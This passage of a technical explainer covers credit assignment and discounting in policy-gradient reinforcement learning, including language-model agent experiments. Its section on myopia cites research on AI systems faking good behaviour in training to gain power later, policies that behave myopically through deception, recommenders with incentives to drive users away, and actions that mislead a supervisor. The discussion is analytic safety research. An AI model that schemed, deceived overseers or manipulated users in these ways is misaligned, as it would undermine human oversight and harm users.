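Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar barrier for language models in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as an automatic check of the final answer. The researchers analysed a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained with REINFORCE to apply a list of operations in the right order. The network could already carry out a single operation but had to learn which one came next, and was rewarded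 only for a correct final result. They proved that it learns short lists, but that beyond a critical length the gradient is exponentially small at the start of training. With supervised training on the intermediate steps, the network can learn longer lists.

Training on a mixture of problem lengths can also overcome the weak signal. Short problems provide a usable gradient from the start, and what the network learns from them lets it solve slightly longer problems often enough to learn from those too. If the lengths in the mixture are too far apart, progress stops for long periods and then resumes abruptly. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model to multiply numbers with different mixtures of digit lengths.

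### Choosing between a quick reward and a chain

Now suppose the learner can avoid the chain by choosing action A, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action B gives a reward of 10, but only if the learner then makes four right choices, and it currently gets each one right half the time. B is therefore worth $10/16=0.625$ under the current policy, so the exact gradient raises the probability of A, although a learner that had mastered the later choices would get ten times as much reward from B as from A.

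The later choices improve in the meantime, so the outcome depends on which change is faster. Let $q$ be the probability of B and $c$ the probability of each later right choice. The expected reward is

$$J=(1-q)+10\,q\,c^4$$

If each choice has its own sigmoid parameter, the slope of $J$ is $q(1-q)(10c^4-1)$ for the parameter that controls B and $10\,q\,c^4(1-c)$ for each of the four later ones. When all probabilities are one half, these slopes are −0.094 and +0.156, so $q$ falls at first, but $c$ rises faster. Once $c$ passes 0.562, the expected reward from B exceeds 1 and the slope for B becomes positive. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.2, the probability of B falls from 0.5 to 0.479 over the first eight updates and rises from the ninth onwards.

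A less capable starting policy does much worse. Suppose the learner initially makes each later choice correctly one time in four, so that B is worth only 0.039. Both slopes contain the factor $q$ because the learner practises the later choices only when it takes B, so the learning that would make B worthwhile slows down as B becomes rarer. With exact gradients, the probability of B falls to about 1 in 30,000 before it recovers, and the fall and recovery together take a few hundred thousand updates. A learner working from sampled episodes would hardly ever try B at that probability, and most training runs would end long before the probability recovered.

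In this example, the exact gradient can delay the better choice beyond any practical training time, though it doesn't trap the learner permanently. Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent with separate parameters for each situation eventually reaches the best policy if every situation has some chance of starting an episode and the steps are small enough. They left open the case where some situations never start an episode. That case includes this example, where every episode starts with the choice between A and B, so their theorem gives no guarantee here.

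As in the earlier examples, the delay itself makes no difference. But in many tasks the larger, later reward also requires more correct choices, so an unskilled learner will often behave as if it preferred quick rewards.

### Long tasks for language-model agents

Experiments with language-model agents show that training becomes less reliable on long tasks, though they rarely isolate the reason. Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, using several methods, including REINFORCE++, which drops PPO's critic and adds a penalty at each token for drifting from a reference model. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps by writing code, the model trained with REINFORCE++ scored 0.175 at step 40 but only 0.035 by step 101. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, its score fell from 0.327 before training to zero by step 80.

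Shan and colleagues attribute the collapse of REINFORCE++ to the growth of variance over long episodes, but their other results suggest that something else about the method also contributes. GRPO also gives every token in an episode the same credit, yet it didn't collapse. It raised the average success rate from 9.7% to 12.5% on AppWorld and from 8.1% to 68.9% on WebShop. (The untrained model's 8.1% doesn't match the 0.327 in the account of the collapse, so the two sets of WebShop scores aren't directly comparable.) REINFORCE++ matched GRPO on single-turn programming problems but did badly on single-turn mathematics. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 18.3%, compared with 25.4% for the untrained model and 41.7% for GRPO.

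Zheng and colleagues controlled episode length more directly. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 blank cells. The model could fill at most one cell per turn and was rewarded only for a complete solution. They compared PPO and GRPO with an evolution strategy. This method makes random changes to the model's weights, plays whole episodes with each changed version, and moves the weights towards the changes that did best. Its update doesn't sum scores over actions, so it avoids the noise from that sum. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

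| Method | 5 blanks | 10 blanks | 15 blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.5 | 31.3 | 10.4 |
| PPO | 90.6 | 56.3 | 0 |
| GRPO | 85.4 | 67.7 | 40.6 |
| Evolution strategy | 89.6 | 62.5 | 53.1 |

The evolution strategy scored highest only on the longest puzzles, as the noise argument predicts. But the evidence is thin. Each test set had 32 puzzles, so the evolution strategy's lead over GRPO at 15 blanks was only four puzzles, and the GRPO score comes from the better of two configurations. PPO's failure is more striking. According to Zheng and colleagues, its critic never learned to make useful predictions from such rare rewards.

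Wei and colleagues published the largest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, in November 2026. They varied both the number of episodes per update and the length of the task, so one can see whether more data can compensate for longer episodes. Their tasks included two standard control problems, Pendulum and HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot), with all reward given at the end of the episode. PPO used its critic's predictions as well as actual rewards. The table shows how many episodes per update GRPO needed to match a version of PPO that relied moderately on those predictions.

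| Task | Maximum length | GRPO compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 actions | ahead from 4 episodes per update |
| Pendulum | 25 actions | ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 actions | level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 actions | ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 actions | level from 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 actions | still behind at 65,536 |
| Mathematics (language model) | 1 turn | level from 1,024 |
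| Computer terminal tasks (language model) | 64 turns | level from 2,048 |

In both control problems, GRPO needed much more data when episodes were longer. The language-model results suggest the same effect but are weaker evidence, because the two tasks used different models and the terminal experiment had only one training run per setting. More episodes reduce noise but can't correct the bias of a faulty critic, which helps explain why GRPO caught up.

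### What better credit recovers

Wei and colleagues found that a critic can help most when episodes are long and data is scarce, but in Zheng and colleagues' experiment the critic did not help on such a task. One likely reason for the difference is that Wei and colleagues gave their critics information hidden from the policy. In the mathematics task, for example, the critic received the reference answer and a worked solution, and it had also been trained in advance. A critic trained from scratch has as few successes to learn from as the policy does.

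Another approach gives credit to whole turns. An agent's turn may contain hundreds of tokens but often amounts to one decision, such as running a search. Among the methods in Zhang's survey, Turn-PPO treats each complete response as a single action and reports steadier training and better final results than ordinary PPO on WebShop and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. AgentPRM trains a critic to estimate each turn's value from the critic's own estimate for the next turn. It reports eight times the sample efficiency of estimating those values by running many continuations, which uses a lot of resources when each continuation needs a fresh copy of the environment.

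Hindsight methods estimate which actions mattered after the episode is over. Jiang and colleagues convert each action and its context into a vector that represents its meaning, then compare the actions in all episodes with those in successful ones. Actions that resemble those in successful episodes get extra credit, even if their own episode failed. The comparison introduces some bias, but it lets the method pool evidence from differently worded versions of the same search.

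In tests on question answering with a search tool, using a seven-billion-parameter model and three runs per method, GRPO averaged 39.5% and its reward sometimes collapsed suddenly during training. PPO was steadier but learned more slowly, and averaged 40.5%. The hindsight method reached 44.1% when it drew its successful examples from current episodes and 43.9% with a fixed collection gathered beforehand. With a three-billion-parameter model, the fixed collection did better, at 39.2% against 37.5%, while GRPO and PPO both scored just under 35%. A fixed collection helps most when the policy rarely succeeds, because the learner can still tell promising actions from poor ones in a batch that contains no successes.

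Shan and colleagues show the model one of its own correct solutions and measure how much this changes its prediction for each token of another attempt. Tokens whose predictions barely change count for less in the GRPO update, on the theory that they are routine. This raised the average success rate from GRPO's 12.5% to 22.4% on AppWorld, and from 68.9% to 77.9% on WebShop. When every attempt in a group fails, there is no correct solution to show, so the method rewards variety instead.

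Zhang warns against treating hindsight scores as measurements of an action's causal effect. Some methods use a language model to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the estimate depends on that model's judgement. Measuring the real effect requires restoring the environment to its state before the action, trying an alternative and comparing the results, which is often impossible when the agent is working with live websites or people.

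## What it means to call a learner myopic

A learner can take a quick reward and miss a larger, later one even though its update counts both in full, as the earlier example of choosing between a sure reward and a chain of right choices showed. An observer might call that learner myopic, the field's usual word for short-sighted. Whether that is correct depends on which of three meanings they intend.

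Calling a learner myopic can mean that its update counts only the rewards within a short window after each action, perhaps a single step. It can also mean that the update ignores how behaviour in one episode changes later episodes, however long each episode is. Or it can mean that the trained policy itself chooses a small gain soon over a larger one later. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post about AI safety, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and warns that myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic policy.

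Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false:

- **Only near rewards count.** A robot collects gold coins around the clock. Its designer calls each day an episode, but the update credits every action with the coins of the next ten minutes, even when those minutes run past midnight. The trained policy might still aim for as many coins as possible over all time, because that goal can earn just as much in any ten minutes as a shorter one. Carlsmith raises this possibility in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which asks whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later.
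- **Later episodes don't count.** A chess program credits every move with the result of the game, even if the game lasts another hundred moves. It learns to give up its queen for a checkmate thirty moves later, but nothing that happens in the next game affects the update.
- **The policy cares only about the near term.** A thermostat heats a tent that loses its warmth within a minute. Its designer calls each day an episode but credits each action with comfort over the following month. Since no action has a lasting effect, the thermostat can earn the highest possible return by choosing whatever makes the next reading comfortable. If it did the same in a stone house that takes hours to warm up, it would switch the heater on too late.

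The policy's own preferences are hard to infer from its behaviour. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives a reward of 1 in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. A policy that cares only about the current episode should apparently press it, but might refrain if it can reason about its situation and expects earlier versions of itself to have decided as it does. If it presses, they probably pressed too, which makes its total for this episode −9 rather than the 0 it could probably expect from refraining. It might also refrain simply because it has the near-term goal of not pressing buttons.

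### The designer's episode and the incentivised episode

The word "episode" causes similar confusion. Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" for the unit that a designer chooses, a natural-seeming stretch of time with a reward at the end, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation with a user for a chatbot. The "incentivised episode" is the span over which training penalises the policy for failing to optimise. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this span can be much shorter than six months but not longer, because no update could have responded to anything after 1 July.

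The incentivised episode and the unit that engineers call an episode often coincide, because designers tend to choose units that end with a reward and a reset. In chess, for example, each game starts from a fresh board. Conversations are less separate. Suppose a flattering reply on Monday puts a user in a good mood and raises the rating of Tuesday's conversation. If REINFORCE treats each conversation as an episode, Tuesday's rating multiplies only the scores of Tuesday's tokens, so it does not reinforce Monday's reply. If the company instead collected one rating a week and credited every reply from that week with it, the incentivised episode would be a week, even if the engineers still called each conversation an episode.

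Carlsmith's test case is an agent that each day either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designer treats each day as an episode. As Carlsmith understands it, a plain policy gradient teaches the agent to take, even though an agent that always gives receives 10 a day instead of 1. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested a similar dilemma experimentally, and REINFORCE did learn to take. Carlsmith remained unsure why, because a day that begins with a gift goes unusually well, and the update might therefore strengthen the policy that led to the gift.

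A gift that arrives before the action doesn't change the average push on the parameter, because the score averages to zero. Suppose the agent takes or gives with equal probability, and the score is +0.5 for taking and −0.5 for giving. On a day without a gift, taking earns 1 and pushes the parameter 0.5 towards taking, while giving earns 0 and has no effect. After a gift, taking earns 11 and pushes 5.5 towards taking, while giving earns 10 and pushes 5 towards giving. The average push is 0.25 towards taking on both kinds of day, so the gift only adds noise, as does any reward that comes before the action.

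A designer can also choose a unit that is too short. Language models first learn to predict the next token. A transformer reuses the intermediate results it computes at one token when it predicts later ones, so during training, errors at later tokens change how it computes those results. Carlsmith points out that someone who treated each prediction as an episode would wrongly conclude that training never pushes the model to prepare for later tokens.

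Forecasts complicate the definition further. Suppose an action at time 1 brings in coins at time 5. If the designer updates the policy at time 6, the update responds to the coins. A supervisor who predicts the coins at time 2 and updates the policy at time 3 might make the same change. Carlsmith doesn't extend the incentivised episode to time 5 in the supervisor's case, because coins that arrive at time 5 can't have caused an update at time 3. But Carlsmith accepts that forecasts could train a policy for the long term within a short episode, for instance if a company rewards actions that seem likely to raise its long-term profit. *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025) discusses a training method of this kind, called MONA, which optimises single actions against a human's view of whether they are good overall.

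### An objection to the incentivised episode

A reader on LessWrong, the forum where Carlsmith posted this part of the report, objected that the concept of the incentivised episode is confused. Carlsmith describes the episode as a span beyond which we can know "by definition" that training doesn't directly pressure the model to care. The reader argued that the only such span is the whole of training. We can settle by definition which events shape the updates, but not which goals those updates encourage.

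In the reader's example, a designer inspects a network's internals and rewards signs that it cares about what happens after some date. The reward arrives before that date, so no later event can affect the update. But the designer is deliberately training the network to care about the distant future, so it would be misleading to say that training doesn't directly pressure it to do so. Similar effects could arise by accident, because success within the episode may make a long-term goal more likely without requiring one. The reader compared this to keeping a number small, which also keeps its square small, whichever of the two one means to control. The reader proposed the name "incentivizing episode" for the span of time whose events create the incentives.

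The comment received no reply, but Carlsmith concedes part of the point in the report. If a long-term goal earns more reward within the episode than a short-term one, Carlsmith agrees that it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the long-term goal, but still calls that goal "beyond-episode" because the updates respond causally only to events within the episode.

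In REINFORCE, a reward outside an action's window can't enter the update for that action, whatever goals the updates end up producing. This is a narrow claim about what causes the updates, and defining the learner as myopic can't rule out pressure towards long-term goals.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether an incentive exists and how a learner responds to it. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

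Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends content and scores higher the better it predicts what users will click. Suppose it predicts 90% of clicks by sports fans but only 50% of clicks by everyone else. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 70%. If everyone except the sports fans left, its accuracy would rise to 90%, so there is an incentive to drive the others away. When a learner's outputs change its future inputs in this way, Krueger and colleagues call the change auto-induced distributional shift.

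The designer can hide this incentive by using a myopic algorithm. If the update for each recommendation counts only that visit's click, next month's easier audience can't strengthen the recommendations that drove people away. But an outer loop that periodically replaces the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones responds to the change in audience, so it can reveal the incentive without any change to the score.

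Even then, the system may not pursue the incentive. Working out which recommendations drive people away may be too hard, or the system may gain more by predicting better or changing individual users' interests. This makes hidden incentives difficult to detect, because a learner that doesn't change its audience may only lack the skill or training to do so. Krueger and colleagues therefore used environments so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it. One was the dilemma in which they tested REINFORCE with a one-step window.

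The distinction separates two learners that look equally short-sighted. One is the unskilled learner that almost stopped trying the chain of four right choices. With exact gradients, it would eventually have reached the larger reward, so the incentive was revealed but not yet pursued. The other is a REINFORCE learner that treats each press of the button as a separate episode. Its incentive to refrain is hidden, and more training only makes it press more reliably.

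A learner can still show a behaviour when the incentive for it is hidden. A recommender might drive users away by accident, and it would have no incentive to prevent that. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this to giving the recommender an incentive to keep users exactly as they are, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument.

### Why the boundaries matter

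Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that learning tends to produce short-sightedness by default, without anyone designing it in. The argument runs through two posts, *Partial Agency* and *The Credit Assignment Problem*. Applied to policy gradients, it has five premises:

1. To improve from feedback, a learner has to connect rewards with actions. The critical action might come at step 12 and its payoff at step 32.
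2. Policy-gradient methods make this connection by averaging over many trials, not by predicting what each action will cause.
3. Averaging works only if the learner faces the same kinds of situation many times. Designers usually arrange this by dividing experience into episodes.
4. Dividing experience in this way assumes that the rewards in one episode don't depend on actions in another.
5. If they do depend on them, a gain in a later episode strengthens the behaviour that exploits the opportunity there, but not the earlier behaviour that created it. Any cost of creating the opportunity still counts against the earlier behaviour.

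Training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward within an episode, even if it reduces the reward in later episodes. By choosing where episodes begin and end, the designer therefore determines which trade-offs the learner can learn.

In the button example, this choice changes what the learner learns, even though the button and its rewards stay the same. If each round is its own episode, pressing gets a credit of +1 and the learner learns to press. If the designer groups the rounds in pairs, pressing in the first round of a pair earns +1 and then −10 in the second, so its credit is −9. Pressing in the second round still gets +1, because the penalty falls in the next pair. A policy that can tell the two rounds apart learns to refrain in the first and press in the second. With a hundred rounds per episode, it learns to refrain for 99 rounds and press in the last.

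Premise 3 needs qualification. Demski revised *The Credit Assignment Problem* after readers pointed out that policy gradients can work without episodes. Averaging also works if the learner credits each reward to all its earlier actions, however long ago it took them. Demski thought this still required ergodicity, meaning roughly that the environment keeps returning to the same situations whatever the learner does, but was unsure which assumptions were essential.

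The 1999 paper by Sutton and colleagues supports this view. One version of their policy gradient theorem covers tasks that never end, where the aim is a high average reward per step. It assumes ergodicity, meaning that the long-run frequency of each situation exists and doesn't depend on where the learner started. Because this version has no episode boundaries, the exact gradient accounts for every delayed effect on average reward. Policy gradients therefore don't need episodes, but if a designer imposes them, they limit what the learner can learn. The ergodicity assumption may be little help in practice, since Demski expects the real world to take longer than the remaining life of the universe to return to the same situations.

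One reader of *Partial Agency* suggested a simpler explanation. Learning algorithms treat data points as independent samples, and in reinforcement learning each episode is one data point, so the algorithm can't represent one episode's influence on the next. Demski replied that the effect doesn't depend on assuming independence. Some predictors don't assume it and still give each hypothesis credit only for predicting correctly. A hypothesis that makes the data easier to predict gains no advantage over another that only benefits from the easier data. For REINFORCE with separate episodes, both explanations lead to the same result, because the update never multiplies an earlier episode's scores by a later episode's rewards.

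Another reader doubted that such boundaries rule out far-sighted policies. A policy with long-term goals could behave myopically during training because it discounts the future or is deceptive, and it might be simpler than a truly myopic one. Demski agreed that simplicity could make such policies appear in practice, but argued that if training penalises manipulation across episodes, it should eventually select against policies that attempt it.

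*The Credit Assignment Problem* also contains a broader conjecture that learning to act always requires some kind of model and that models always bring some form of myopia. Demski didn't assign this a high probability, and the argument about REINFORCE doesn't depend on it.

### A test for any training set-up

The sense in which a training set-up is short-sighted depends on which later events can causally change the update for a given action. In REINFORCE, we can identify these events by finding the action's score in the update, listing the numbers that multiply it, and tracing what those numbers depend on. An event counts only if the action can also influence it. If tomorrow's weather affects the thermostat's reward but the heater can't affect the weather, the weather only adds noise to the update.

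| Set-up | Later events that can change an action's update | Later events that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a one-step window | The next reading | The temperature half an hour later |
| Chess program trained on whole games | The remaining moves and the result | Later games |
| Chatbot with one rating per conversation | The rest of the conversation and its rating | The user's next conversation |
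| Single actions approved in advance | The supervisor's judgement | What the action actually leads to |

The last row depends on when the supervisor judges each action. If the supervisor waits to see what follows an action before approving it, later events affect the update, even though each action still has its own separate reward. A series of actions that misleads the supervisor about the outcome could then earn approval for every step.

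The same question applies to anything else that changes or selects the policy. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies it to whole AI systems. It predicts that an AI will have motivations whose behaviour causes those motivations to be selected, and it traces the causes in a graph. In an updated version, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the graph shows the possible consequences of an AI's actions, including whether the pattern behind them keeps its influence during deployment. If an AI keeps learning after its release, selection continues too. A reply in the discussion of the behavioral selection model suggests choosing a time during deployment and tracing everything that gives a motivation influence at that time.

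## Discounted and cut-off reward windows

The set-ups in the previous section counted a later reward either in full or not at all. Discounting instead multiplies each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. The discounted return of the action at step $t$ is

$$G_t^\gamma=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

up to the end of the episode. At $\gamma=1$ this is the reward-to-go, and at $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward remains. Tasks that never end usually need a $\gamma$ below 1, since otherwise the sum can be infinite. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows, a reward of 1 at every step then adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

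A hard cut-off counts the first $n$ rewards in full and ignores the rest. A discounted window has the same total weight as a hard cut-off of length $1/(1-\gamma)$, which researchers call the effective horizon. The table shows how much a reward counts in each kind of window.

| Window | 1 step later | 10 steps later | 100 steps later | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 |
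| First 10 rewards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 |
| First 100 rewards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| $\gamma=0.999$ | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1,000 |

Over a third of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, so the horizon is not a sharp cutoff. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 later, the length of the delay made no difference. With discounting, the average update favours the 3 only for delays of up to 10 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and up to 109 steps at $\gamma=0.99$.

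A hard cut-off can also reverse which course of action the update favours. Suppose one course leads to a reward of 1 in 9 steps and another to a reward of 3 in 12 steps. If only rewards from the next ten steps count, the update favours the first. Three steps later, both rewards lie inside the window, and the update favours switching to the second. Discounting never causes this reversal, because the three extra steps of delay always multiply the larger reward by the same extra factor, $\gamma^3$.

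### Why designers shorten the window

A shorter window reduces noise but introduces bias, a systematic error that more data can't remove. Suppose each step of a 1,000-step episode gives an independent random reward with a variance of 1, unaffected by the first action. The undiscounted return then has a variance of about 1,000. Discounting reduces this to about $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about 50 at $\gamma=0.99$ and about 5 at $\gamma=0.9$. But if the first action does have an effect 100 steps later, that effect counts for 37% of its true size at $\gamma=0.99$ and for almost nothing at $\gamma=0.9$.

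Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, reports from earlier work that discounting can also reduce the error in a critic's predictions of the return.

A discount factor can therefore be part of the goal, if the designer values early reward more, or just a way to make learning less noisy, if the designer wants the highest total reward. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) uses $\gamma$ in the second way, as a setting of the algorithm. The difference matters because the usual update doesn't exactly follow either goal, discounted reward or total reward.

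### The missing outer discount

If discounted reward is the goal, the designer wants to maximise $J_\gamma=\mathbb{E}[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2r_3+\dots]$, where the discount runs from the start of the episode. The gradient of this quantity is

$$\nabla J_\gamma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\,e_t\,G_t^\gamma\Big]$$

It contains two discounts. The one inside $G_t^\gamma$ runs from the action to the reward, and the outer one, $\gamma^{t-1}$, runs from the start of the episode to the action. Most implementations keep the first and drop the second:

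$$F=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t e_t\,G_t^\gamma\Big]$$

A practical reason to drop the outer discount is that the learner would otherwise hardly improve its behaviour late in the episode. At $\gamma=0.99$, the discount would shrink the update for an action at step 500 to less than 1% of its size. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of PPO that restores the factor. Ordinary PPO does better in some tasks, possibly because the later steps help the network learn useful features.

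Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library, including PPO. All eight leave out the outer discount, but only one of the original papers points this out. Two others, the A3C and ACKTR papers, wrongly present the resulting formula as the gradient of expected discounted return.

### Why the update need not be a gradient

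Nota and Thomas proved that, for every $\gamma$ below 1, the usual update can fail to be the gradient of any function, including discounted reward. Following it is therefore not guaranteed to be gradient ascent on any objective.

Their example has two choices. At the first, action A leads to the second choice and action B ends the episode. At the second, A gives a reward of 1, B gives nothing, and the episode ends either way. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of A at the two choices, each a sigmoid of its own parameter, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$. Write $p_i'=p_i(1-p_i)$ for the slope of each sigmoid. The two components of the usual update are

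$$F_1=\gamma\,p_2\,p_1',\qquad F_2=p_1\,p_2'$$

The reward comes one step after the first choice but immediately after the second, so $F_1$ contains a factor of $\gamma$ and $F_2$ doesn't. With the outer discount, $F_2$ would also contain $\gamma$, and the two components would be the slopes of $\gamma p_1p_2$, the expected discounted reward.

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ were the slopes of any smooth function, the rate at which $F_1$ changes with $\theta_2$ would have to equal the rate at which $F_2$ changes with $\theta_1$. Both would be the same second derivative, and the order of differentiation makes no difference. But here

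$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial\theta_2}=\gamma\,p_1'p_2',\qquad\frac{\partial F_2}{\partial\theta_1}=p_1'p_2'$$

These differ at every setting of the parameters unless $\gamma=1$.

Changing the probabilities around a closed loop shows what the mismatch means. Suppose $\gamma=1/2$ and both probabilities start at 0.25. We raise $p_1$ to 0.75, then raise $p_2$ to 0.75, then lower $p_1$ back to 0.25, and finally lower $p_2$ back to 0.25. Adding up the slopes along these four steps gives $0.0625+0.375-0.1875-0.125=0.125$. The total would be zero if the slopes came from a single function, so no function has these slopes.

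The result does no harm in this example because, for any $\gamma$ above 0, both components are positive, so both probabilities still rise towards 1, which is the best policy. The theorem applies only to the average update over whole episodes from the current policy. It doesn't cover methods that reuse old data or add other terms. In one-step episodes, the outer discount is always 1, so dropping it changes nothing.

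### Two cautionary cases

Nota and Thomas then asked where the usual update can lead. In their first case, action A gives a reward of 1 immediately, and action B gives a reward of 2 two steps later. With $\gamma=1/2$, B's reward counts as only 0.5. If $p$ is the probability of A, the expected discounted and total rewards are

$$J_{1/2}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12p,\qquad J_1=2-p$$

The update is $\tfrac12p(1-p)$, which is always positive, so $p$ approaches 1. The policy at $p=1$ is the best possible for discounted reward and the worst possible for total reward. The missing outer discount doesn't affect this result, because only the first choice matters. This is an ordinary effect of discounting, and a $\gamma$ closer to 1 only lengthens the delay needed to produce it. At $\gamma=0.99$, it happens if B's reward comes 69 or more steps later.

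In their second, more surprising case, the learner chooses between A and B twice, and a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing A each time. The rewards are as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first choice | +1 | −1 |
| Reward for the second choice | −2 | +2 |
| Reward one step after the second choice | +100 | −100 |

With $\gamma=0$, the discounted objective contains only the first reward, which averages $J_0=2p-1$. The second choice adds 98 in total if it is A and −98 if it is B, so the expected total reward is $J_1=198p-99$. Always choosing A is therefore best by both measures.

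The usual update with $\gamma=0$ credits each choice with its own immediate reward. The first choice contributes $2p(1-p)$ and the second contributes $-4p(1-p)$, giving

$$F=-2p(1-p)$$

This is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so repeated updates drive $p$ towards 0. The first reward falls to −1 and the total to −99, both the worst possible values. The calculation uses exact averages, so sampling noise doesn't cause this. With the outer discount, the second choice would have a weight of zero, so the update would be $2p(1-p)$ and $p$ would approach 1.

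One might expect a learner with a one-step window to secure at least the first reward. But applying a one-step window at every step means trying to raise the immediate reward of every choice at once. In this case the first two rewards add up to $1-2p$ on average, and the update is exactly the slope of that sum. B gains more at the second choice than it loses at the first, and the −100 that follows lies outside the window. (The update here is a gradient, as it always is with one parameter, so this failure doesn't depend on the theorem.)

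With a separate parameter for each choice, the learner would choose A first and B second, getting the first reward but ending with a total of −97. Nota and Thomas argue that sharing parameters is not contrived, since neural networks do it and a learner that can't tell two situations apart has to treat them alike.

### How large the error is

The second case needs an extreme discount, because the update is $(200\gamma-2)\,p(1-p)$, which points the right way when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.01. With a longer delay, a milder discount can cause the same problem. If the reward of +100 or −100 came 459 steps after the second choice, even $\gamma=0.99$ would drive $p$ to 0.

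Nota's 2022 paper gives a general formula for the error, taking total reward as the goal. Let $V_\gamma(x)$ be the expected discounted return from situation $x$, and let $d(x)$ again be the expected number of visits to $x$ in an episode. Then

$$F=\nabla J-(1-\gamma)\sum_xV_\gamma(x)\,\nabla d(x)$$

At $\gamma=0$, the subtracted term is the episodic form of the term that the one-step rule left out for the thermostat. Nota proved that the size of the subtracted term is at most a constant times $1-\gamma$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the bound to a tenth. But the constant can be large, because it grows with the number of situations and the largest possible return. In the second case, the true slope of total reward is $198\,p(1-p)$ and the error is $200(1-\gamma)\,p(1-p)$.

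The bound suggests raising $\gamma$ towards 1 during training. Nota proved that with exact average updates this recovers the usual guarantee for gradient ascent on total reward, provided $1-\gamma$ shrinks at least in proportion to the learning rate. For example, at update $i$ the learning rate could be $1/i$ and $\gamma$ could be $1-1/i$, which reaches 0.99 at the hundredth update. The guarantee is only that the gradient shrinks to zero, so the learner may still stop at a local optimum. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) describes such schedules as impractical for language models, because discounting early in training suppresses the one reward at the end of the answer and the scale of the rewards keeps changing.

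Wang and colleagues show that the usual update eventually reaches the best policy for discounted reward, even without the outer discount, if each situation has its own parameters and some chance of starting an episode. Leaving out the discount can make learning faster or slower, depending on which situations the best policy visits. The result doesn't apply to the second cautionary case, because the two choices there share a parameter.

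### Removing the discount

At $\gamma=1$ the usual update is the true gradient of total reward, so the problem disappears. Most convergence proofs assume a $\gamma$ below 1, but *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) proves a policy gradient theorem and convergence results for undiscounted tasks with no fixed time limit. The proofs assume that total rewards stay finite, which holds for a language model that receives one reward at the end. The theorem also requires every action to have nonzero probability, because the expected return can jump when a policy rules out an action completely, and it has no gradient at a jump.

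For tasks that never end, designers can maximise average reward per step, as in the version of the policy gradient theorem discussed earlier. But the long-run average is unaffected by rewards received before behaviour settles down. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives an example in which every policy averages −1 per step in the long run, so all policies are equally good by that measure. Discounting selects the better policy only if $\gamma$ exceeds $10/11$, a threshold that designers can't easily work out without knowing the environment.

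The following environment has both properties. In the first state, one action gives 10 and moves the learner permanently to a second state, which gives −1 per step. The other action gives 5 and moves the learner there only half the time. Either way, the learner collects 10 on average before the losses begin. The second action is better by 1 because it delays the losses by an average of one step, but when $\gamma$ is below $10/11$, taking the 10 immediately gives a higher discounted return.

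A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher's method approximates this in two stages. It first maximises the long-run average reward, and then, among policies that tie, it maximises the reward they collect before reaching a steady state. A penalty keeps the second stage from lowering the long-run average.

### Discounts in language-model training

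According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma=1$, which means they do not discount rewards within an answer, and few researchers have tried other values. Lambert explains that training optimises the answer as a whole, not individual tokens. In a 10,000-token answer with one reward at the end, discounting by token with even $\gamma=0.999$ would give the first token less than 0.005% of the last token's credit.

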